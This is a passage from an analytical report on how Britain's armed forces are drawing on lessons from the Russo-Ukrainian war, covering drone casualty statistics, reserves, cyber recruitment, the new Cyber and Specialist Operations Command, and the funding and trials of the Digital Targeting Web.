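Hockenhull's "worthless" remark still largely holds after these changes, because a cable is itself a form of protection. But they weaken the case for spending on jammers. Soldiers increasingly have to stop drones physically, with guns, interceptor drones and nets over supply roads. Kostiuk and colleagues say in their summary that fibre-optic drones made the electronic warfare race "obsolete", but later in the study they say only that the cables have "partially neutralized" electronic warfare equipment. The second claim is more convincing, because jamming and false navigation signals can still throw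 missiles and artillery off target.

The dates in this history are too rough to show which side adapted faster. They give only the season or year of each change, and Kostiuk and colleagues warn that tactical lessons about drones, AI and electronic warfare can go out of date within weeks.

### Where the numbers come from

The best-known statistic about drones in this war is that they cause about 80% of casualties. Kostiuk and colleagues put the share at under 10% in 2022 and over 70–80% by 2025, citing an interview with a captain who commands a Ukrainian drone platoon. Army Technology gave a figure of "up to 80%" in 2025. The Australian Army Research Centre also gives about 80%, and adds that drones account for 60–70% of Russia's damaged and destroyed equipment. The Kyiv Independent gave a figure of around 80% in 2026.

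These publications may all be repeating the same few Ukrainian estimates, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than it looks. The large increase is plausible given how many drones both sides now make, but the exact share is much less certain. A rising share also doesn't necessarily mean that drones are killing more people, because their share of casualties goes up if artillery units run short of shells.

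In April and May 2023, Watling and Reynolds interviewed members of ten Ukrainian brigades, including officers of all ranks and some enlisted soldiers. They also spoke to staff officers who collected lessons from the fighting. They compared these accounts with the observations of Ukraine's foreign partners and with public images, and mostly reported points on which several people agreed. They called the result "reportage" and told readers not to treat it as an academic analysis.

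This method is useful for learning what soldiers in different places are experiencing, but less useful for producing totals. The interviewees were on one side of the war. Most of them are anonymous, so other researchers cannot interview them again. Soldiers who need more drones also have a reason to stress how many they lose. The report leaves out Ukrainian tactics because publishing them would help Russia. Kostiuk and colleagues had similar trouble with arms companies, some of which refused interviews or would not share technical data.

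RUSI's *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* surveys the fighting in 2024 and points out where military aid to Ukraine could improve. That purpose is legitimate, but it draws attention to Ukraine's shortages. Unit records of every flight, with the cause of each loss, would settle many of these questions, though Ukraine is unlikely to publish them while the war continues.

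### Soldiers and reserves

At a RUSI conference on reserve forces in December 2024, Alistair Carns, then the minister for veterans, said that in a large war the British Army would be "expended" in six months to a year at the casualty rates then seen in Ukraine, even as part of a coalition. He wanted the army to be able to create "depth and mass rapidly" in a crisis, mainly from the reserves, but did not conclude that it needed to be bigger.

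At the same event, Hockenhull said that Britain must see reservists as "a strategic capability" and stop using them as "an ad hoc response" to crises, Army Technology reported. Britain's full-time forces had shrunk by 20% since 2012. His remark suggests that he did not expect software to make up for the whole shortage of people, although he may have been thinking of reservists' specialist skills as much as their numbers.

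Software might make an army last longer, but it cannot supply trained soldiers. A hypothetical army of 60,000 that loses 5,000 soldiers a month and gets no replacements would be gone in a year, and would stop being useful well before that. If better drones and warnings halved the losses, it would last two years. It would still need 2,500 trained people every month to stay the same size.

Ukraine is very good at military software and has millions of drones, but it is short of soldiers. At the House of Commons Defence Committee's *One-off Session on the Future of Warfare* (2026), the historian Sir Hew Strachan said that Ukraine still had no effective system of conscription and was "suffering dramatically" as a result, both at the front and in society.

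### Would Britain fight this way?

Carns's estimate assumes that British troops would die at Ukrainian rates, and British experts disagree about whether they would. General Sir Richard Barrons, one of the lead authors of the Strategic Defence Review, told MPs that Britain and NATO "would not fight a war like Ukraine has to fight war", according to UK Defence Journal. He called drones fundamentally important but "not a magic bullet", and expected new defences against them to shift the balance soon. He wanted Britain to be able to build and update drones as fast as the war it was fighting required, rather than end up with a warehouse full of obsolete ones.

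Barrons also wanted an infantry company of about 100 soldiers to be able, within a decade, to destroy ten times as many targets. This is close to Hockenhull's idea of using technology to generate mass. But Barrons described the figure as "more an attitude" than a formula and added, "We will know it when we see it", which leaves no way to check whether the Army has succeeded.

Edward Stringer, a retired air marshal, told the House of Commons Defence Committee in February 2026 that officers who say Britain would not fight like the Ukrainians were making "a very complacent and rather arrogant statement". He said future wars would have much in common with the war in Ukraine, though they would not look exactly like it. He also accused people in the Ministry of Defence of "cherry-picking" lessons that supported their favourite programmes, and wanted an independent commission to identify the lessons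 instead.

Strachan took a position between the two. He said Britain would try to avoid a long war of attrition, but "whether we could avoid it is a rather different question". Russia, after all, had planned a short war. Another witness, Keith Dear, who runs the technology company Cassi, thought Ukraine might be a poor guide for the opposite reason. He believed AI was improving so quickly that planning for crewed or partly crewed systems in 2030 was already a large bet against its progress.

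Sweijs and colleagues asked of each lesson whether it was new, whether it would apply to a NATO war and whether it mattered to European armies. They expected such a war to differ from the one in Ukraine because NATO would have working division and corps headquarters and more sophisticated aircraft and satellites, and because the fear of nuclear escalation might restrain both sides. But cheap drones and constant surveillance would carry over, because neither depends on conditions peculiar to Ukraine.

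An exercise in Estonia in 2025 supports them. Ukrainian drone specialists "eliminated" two battalions in a single day, after NATO units bunched their vehicles together and made little effort to hide. The exercise could not fully reproduce a war, and the units presumably lacked the air support that Barrons would count on. Even so, Russian drone pilots would probably have found those columns just as easy to hit. Barrons may be right about how NATO intends to fight, but its troops will still have to survive drone attacks while fighting that way.

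Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton, the new head of the armed forces, said in September 2025 that the war had changed "perhaps irrevocably" the way people fight. He also said, Army Technology reported, that technological advances had not proved decisive for either side. One would expect this if both sides keep learning at a similar speed, because each new advantage would soon disappear. In that case, learning may be necessary to avoid defeat but not enough to win.

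### Hockenhull's own confirmation bias

Hockenhull's repeated warning about confirmation bias applies to his own lessons, because they fit his job closely. In the February 2024 speech, just before he warned others about bias, he called for investment in his own domain, which he thought could transform the rest of defence. His mistake about the RUSI figure also helped his case by making jamming look responsible for every drone Ukraine lost.

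In the same speech, he conceded that cyber operations alone are "rarely decisive", that his domain had no "silver bullet", and that Britain must also re-equip other parts of its forces. Barrons, who chaired the event for RUSI, was well placed to challenge him.

People with no stake in Strategic Command reached similar conclusions, which is more telling. Sweijs and colleagues recommend electronic warfare equipment for brigades and smaller units, regard software as much more than a supporting tool, and want armies to learn faster from the front. They also recommend explosive drones, decoys, layered air defences and dispersed supply depots, which hardly feature in Hockenhull's speeches on Ukraine. Other chiefs would have been responsible for buying most of those. If bias did shape his lessons, it probably affected which capabilities he left out more than which ones he praised.

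## British programmes and trials: force design and procurement

At DSEI in September 2023, Hockenhull told arms companies that the future was "going to be software defined". A software-defined force can learn quickly only if it can change its software quickly and move data between its systems. He asked the companies to help with both.

### Requests to industry and government

Hockenhull wanted common data standards. The Integration Design Authority would write a blueprint for shared systems, including what information they must exchange and by what rules. Ten systems with ten data formats need up to 45 translators, one for each pair, but at most ten if they translate to and from a shared format.

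He also objected to vendor lock-in, in which a customer cannot change supplier without great cost. If only a drone's maker can alter its software, its users must wait for that company, and pay what it charges, when the enemy changes its jammers. Locked-down data causes a similar problem, because targeting software cannot combine reports that it cannot read. Hockenhull asked companies not to lock down the ministry's data "or indeed yours", and offered the prospect of wider sales across defence. He did not say how the ministry would protect a company's designs from competitors, though that concern is an obvious reason for companies to keep data closed.

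Another request was for assured support in wartime. A force that relies on a company's engineers and updates could lose the use of its equipment if that support stopped. Ukraine's dependence on Starlink carries the same risk.

Hockenhull called for spiral development, fielding an early version and improving it in steps, to deliver equipment faster. A jammer that takes seven years to arrive may work only against the drones of seven years ago. The drawbacks are that soldiers receive an unfinished product and the ministry must sign a contract before anyone knows what the final version will do.

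In his 2022 talk, Hockenhull had already asked for "different financial freedoms" and for more attention to the harm caused by delay. For example, a nine-month review may stop the ministry from wasting £1 million on a poor tool, but it also keeps a good tool from the forces for nine months. That loss does not appear in any budget. He proposed no spending limit or other safeguard for these freedoms.

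Some of these requests conflict. A company can often field a first version sooner if it ignores the common standard, but the forces must then pay to connect it. Hockenhull did not say whether speed or the common standard should take priority.

### Digital recruits

Hockenhull treated staffing as part of the same problem, since software cannot improve quickly without skilled people. At RUSI in February 2024 he called the competition for digital talent the first battle of the next war and said "we are losing that battle". He wanted to sponsor sixth-form students, give them a degree while they served, and pay them for their skills instead of their rank. Recruits would train in cyber before joining a particular service. He expected most to leave for industry by the age of 25, and hoped they would then join the reserves and perhaps return in more senior posts.

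At DSEI in 2023 he announced a sponsorship pilot of 100 bursaries with the Lancashire Skills and Employment Hub, chosen because the National Cyber Force was moving to Samlesbury, near Preston. He planned to expand the scheme into the thousands. In his 2026 interview with The Record he gave no results for the bursaries but described a separate direct-entry course.

A soldier on the traditional route might wait four to seven years to reach a cyber job. The first direct-entry recruits joined in August, did brief basic training, went straight into cyber instruction and graduated in November. Within months they were working in the National Cyber Force and defensive units. One of the roughly 40 recruits dropped out, which Hockenhull said was far below the normal rate for military training.

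One dropout in 40 is 2.5%, but a group this small could have so few dropouts by chance. If the true dropout rate were 10%, a group of 40 would still lose one person or nobody about 8% of the time. Hockenhull described the recruits as highly motivated, so they might have done well on any course. A course of a few months also gives people less time to leave than one of several years. The result shows that the forces can get selected recruits into cyber jobs in months, but not how well they will work, how long they will stay or whether a course for 1,000 people would go as well.

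Staff numbers and pay remain problems. In RUSI's *The Time-Crunch for CyberEM Command's Challenges* (2025), Robert Tollast counted 32 specialists due to train at Shrivenham that year, whereas the Army had re-formed a single unit, 13 Signal Regiment, around a core of roughly 250. Direct entrants could earn £40,000 plus £25,000 in skills pay, which is more than the £51,000 average Tollast gave for a cyber security specialist in London but less than the £87,500 median in advertisements for AI engineers there.

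### CSOC and Hockenhull's part in the changes

In May 2025 the Ministry of Defence's *UK to deliver pioneering battlefield system and bolster cyber warfare capabilities* announced a Cyber and Electromagnetic Command. The command Hockenhull came to lead, Cyber and Specialist Operations Command (CSOC), had a broader remit. It began work that September as a fourth military command beside the Navy, Army and Air Force. It includes a Defence Cyber and Electromagnetic Force and kept Strategic Command's special forces, medical services and overseas bases.

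Air Marshal Suraya Marshall, CSOC's deputy commander, said in her March 2026 *Keynote address* that the command should "eradicate duplication" and speed up the way the forces fight and develop equipment (Marshall, 2026). She confirmed that the new force had started work at the end of 2025, roughly on time.

The Digital Warfighting Group is CSOC's most direct attempt to copy how Ukraine adapts. It will bring together experts from the forces, reserves, industry and universities who can deploy with combat units and change software during the fighting. Marshall said that in Ukraine such changes often take hours and certainly no more than days. Hockenhull had promised the group by July 2026. *The Defence Investment Plan*, which the Ministry of Defence published on 30 June, says only that work on the group is under way.

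Ben Hodges, a retired American general, told a parliamentary committee that July that Britain was "absolutely not" doing enough to learn from Ukraine, according to Forces News' *Absolutely not*. He said the people he spoke to were frustrated by a lack of urgency. This was his impression, and he gave no measure of how fast Britain was learning.

Hockenhull's role in these programmes varied. His command created the Integration Design Authority and the new routes into cyber work, so he can take credit for leading both. As its first commander, he also set up CSOC, though the decision to create it followed the Strategic Defence Review. He led the Digital Targeting Web for only about nine months, from September 2025 until he left in June 2026.

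Hockenhull had only a supporting role in much of the other work. The three services ran their own targeting projects, and the National Armaments Director Group, the ministry's buying and technical organisation, took charge of the targeting web's technical delivery. Hockenhull and his team argued for more money for targeting, but ministers set the budget. He also did not control wider changes to procurement.

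### How the Digital Targeting Web works

The web has three kinds of component. Sensors detect possible threats, deciders work out what the threats are and choose a response, and effectors, such as missiles or cyber operations, carry it out.

In his 2025 DSEI speech Hockenhull insisted that the web was "not a single platform or product", and not a software suite from one supplier. He told companies not to expect one large contract to build it. The ministry would make a series of smaller investments and connect projects that the services already had:

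- the Army's Asgard, a digital system to help soldiers find and attack targets at much greater distances, and Rapstone, a programme to get new weapons to troops quickly
- the Navy's Strike Net
- the RAF's Nexus, which passes information between aircraft and units on the ground

All of these depend on the Digital Backbone, a separate programme meant to supply shared networks, cloud computing and data. According to POST, it brings together 11 sets of digital services.

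POST gives the example of a ship that detects drones heading for a British island base. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its radar picks up 12 drones 60 km from the base, flying at 180 km/h, so they will arrive in 20 minutes. The ship shoots down eight, and its system automatically sends the position, speed and course of the other four to a headquarters. Officers there confirm that these are hostile, see that an RAF jet is close enough and order it to attack. The base receives the same information and prepares its own defences in case the jet misses.

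If someone had to spend four minutes copying the coordinates from a naval system into an RAF one, the drones would fly another 12 km. If the two systems' clocks differed by ten seconds, each drone would appear 500 metres from its true position. The jet's radar will also detect the four drones, and the software has to match them to the four already reported, or the headquarters will think there are eight.

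Officials know about these problems. In its *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), the Ministry of Defence asks industry how to keep a common time across the web, how to match data that different systems describe differently, and how to keep the web working when communications fail.

By 2026 Hockenhull wanted the web to include allies. He told The Record that its real aim was "anybody's sensor to anybody's shooter", which went further than the common summary, "any sensor to any shooter". He thought this required protecting the data itself wherever it goes, instead of protecting individual networks. If each item of data has its own access rules, a Dutch pilot can receive a target's position without seeing the secret British report behind it, though the pilot must still trust that the report is right.

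Hockenhull called uncrewed systems largely "data engines" and feared that, if Britain got the data architecture wrong, quite a lot of its other investment would be wasted. The Ministry of Defence plans to spend over £5 billion on autonomous systems by 2030. He probably overstated the danger for small drones. A drone that can't share its video still helps its own pilot, and Ukrainian units fought effectively in 2022 while soldiers were moving screenshots between apps. But his fear is well founded for the Navy's planned fleet, which will put missiles on some uncrewed vessels and radars on others, because the missile vessels may be unable to find targets without a reliable link to the radars.

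### Funding and deadlines

The government announced more than £1 billion for the web in May 2025. It then accepted the Strategic Defence Review's recommendation to deliver a basic working version in 2026 and the web itself in 2027. In September 2025, Hockenhull gave 2030 as the date for the web to transform British warfighting.

Funding depended on the Defence Investment Plan. The technology trade association techUK (2026) noted that the plan was originally due in autumn 2025, and it appeared about nine months late. The plan allocates £1.8 billion to the web and £5.5 billion to the Digital Backbone over the four financial years to 2029/30. It describes only £740 million of the web's share, which covers targeting, imagery analysis, mapping, navigation and a cloud service for secret data.

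Rozouvan (2026), in *UK DIP 2026*, called the £1.8 billion "additional", but the section of the plan published online does not use that word. If the figure includes the sum announced in 2025, the increase is less than £800 million.

The web and backbone are supposed to receive a further £17 billion or more between 2030 and 2035, or about £3.4 billion a year, compared with £1.8 billion a year before then. This is the least certain part of the funding. The ministry wrote that it was not making a restrictive forecast for the years after 2030, and Hockenhull complained in 2026 that spending reviews set budgets for only four years.

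The targeting web's delivery dates are also hard to reconcile. RUSI's *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web* (Noah Sylvia and Laurence Thomson, 2025) took the government to have promised full operational capability by the end of 2027. The Defence Investment Plan schedules the work of reaching full capability for between 2030 and 2035. Because the web has no defined end state, it is difficult to tell whether the programme has slipped by several years or ministers always meant something more modest by "deliver" in 2027.

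Sylvia returned to the subject on 3 November 2026 in RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*. He found that the programme had strong foundations and significant progress behind it, but that gaps remained in putting its ambitions into practice. The government's deadline for the basic version was then less than two months away.

### Trials in Estonia and Norway

The Army's Asgard is older than CSOC. According to *Killing By Code*, a briefing by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, the Ministry of Defence first announced Asgard in October 2024 as a way to give troops "rapid targeting and decision-support". The Army took a prototype to Estonia for NATO's Exercise Hedgehog in 2025. POST's account confirms the deployment but gives no times, hit rates or error rates.

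To find out how much Asgard helps, the Army could have similar units search for the same targets with and without it. Observers would record how long each unit took, how many targets it missed and how often it picked the wrong one. Even if Asgard helped units find the enemy faster, it would not make British troops harder for the enemy to find.

The test in Norway in March 2026 connected more of the chain. *UK's digital targeting web tested with UK Commando Force in Norway* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that Air Vice-Marshal Simon Strasdin, who directs CSOC's Integrated Warfare Centre, described the test at a London symposium that month. Software engineers worked alongside Royal Marines in the field. The web sent data from British sources to the marines, who passed important data to an allied F-35 and linked to HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket launcher. A damage assessment then went back to the marines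 and to headquarters in Britain.

Strasdin said "we're able to do that in milliseconds". That is plausible for sending data, but people need far longer to read a report, confirm a target and approve a strike. If the whole targeting cycle took 30 minutes and staff spent five of them moving data between systems, instant transfer would cut the total to 25 minutes, a useful reduction of one-sixth. Strasdin did not say how long a full cycle takes, how the old method compared or how many attempts failed.

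The marines also had engineers beside them to fix problems. In a war there might be too few engineers, and the enemy would attack the network. Marshall said that digital networks were often the enemy's main target in Ukraine, and that both sides had struck data links, command posts, power supplies and cloud computing sites. Exercises can imitate only some of this, because heavy jamming would disrupt civilian aircraft and phones.

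British forces used the web with Asgard again in May 2026, in Exercise Arrcade Strike, which involved hundreds of soldiers. Sylvia and Thomson expected a more demanding test at Steadfast Defender 2027, the next round of NATO's largest exercise. In November 2026 Sylvia was still calling for realistic-scale trials that measure battlefield results as well as data flow.

### Objections and official replies

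The Digital Backbone is behind schedule, and its delays could also hold up the web. According to RUSI, the secret cloud appeared to have missed two deadlines by October 2025. The ministry responded in the Defence Investment Plan with more money and a promise of a basic version of the cloud later in 2026. Tollast called the Army's Bowman radio obsolete and doubted that many Boxer armoured vehicles, which could carry newer network equipment, would be ready in time.

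A deeper problem is that the Ministry of Defence's systems are old and separate. Sylvia and Thomson wrote that the ministry did not fully understand what its digital systems consisted of. Officials accept much of this criticism, and the ministry's Challenge Book says that scattered data could harm missions. They plan to keep the existing systems and connect them through shared standards. This is cheaper than starting again, but engineers can't reliably connect systems without knowing what they consist of.

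CSOC may also lack the power to make the services cooperate. Hockenhull said in 2025 that it had authority to "design and implement coherence" in targeting. Sylvia and Thomson thought that it could coordinate the services but had limited authority to compel them, and that it shared responsibility with the National Armaments Director Group. Officials admitted the arrangement was imperfect and said they were willing to change it. A year later, RUSI still recommended giving the web's leaders more authority and resources.

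Campaigners object to the programme's purpose as well as its management. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) raises concerns about human control and the ministry's failure to record civilian harm. The Challenge Book requires people to stay "in the loop" but sets no target for reducing civilian casualties.

MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned in *Rewiring the state* (2026) that the public sector relied on a few large companies, such as Palantir, Microsoft and AWS, and that adversaries could exploit dependence on overseas providers. Their warning concerned government as a whole, but the risk applies to the web too. A foreign supplier, or its government, might restrict an important service during a war.

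The ministry's reply is close to what Hockenhull asked for in 2023. The web must work with any technology provider, use modular parts and remain under British control. The ministry must also own the definitions that give its data meaning. This should make suppliers easier to replace, provided competing companies know which standards to build to. In November 2026, three years after Hockenhull presented the Integration Design Authority to industry, Sylvia was still asking the ministry to publish the web's standards and overall technical design.
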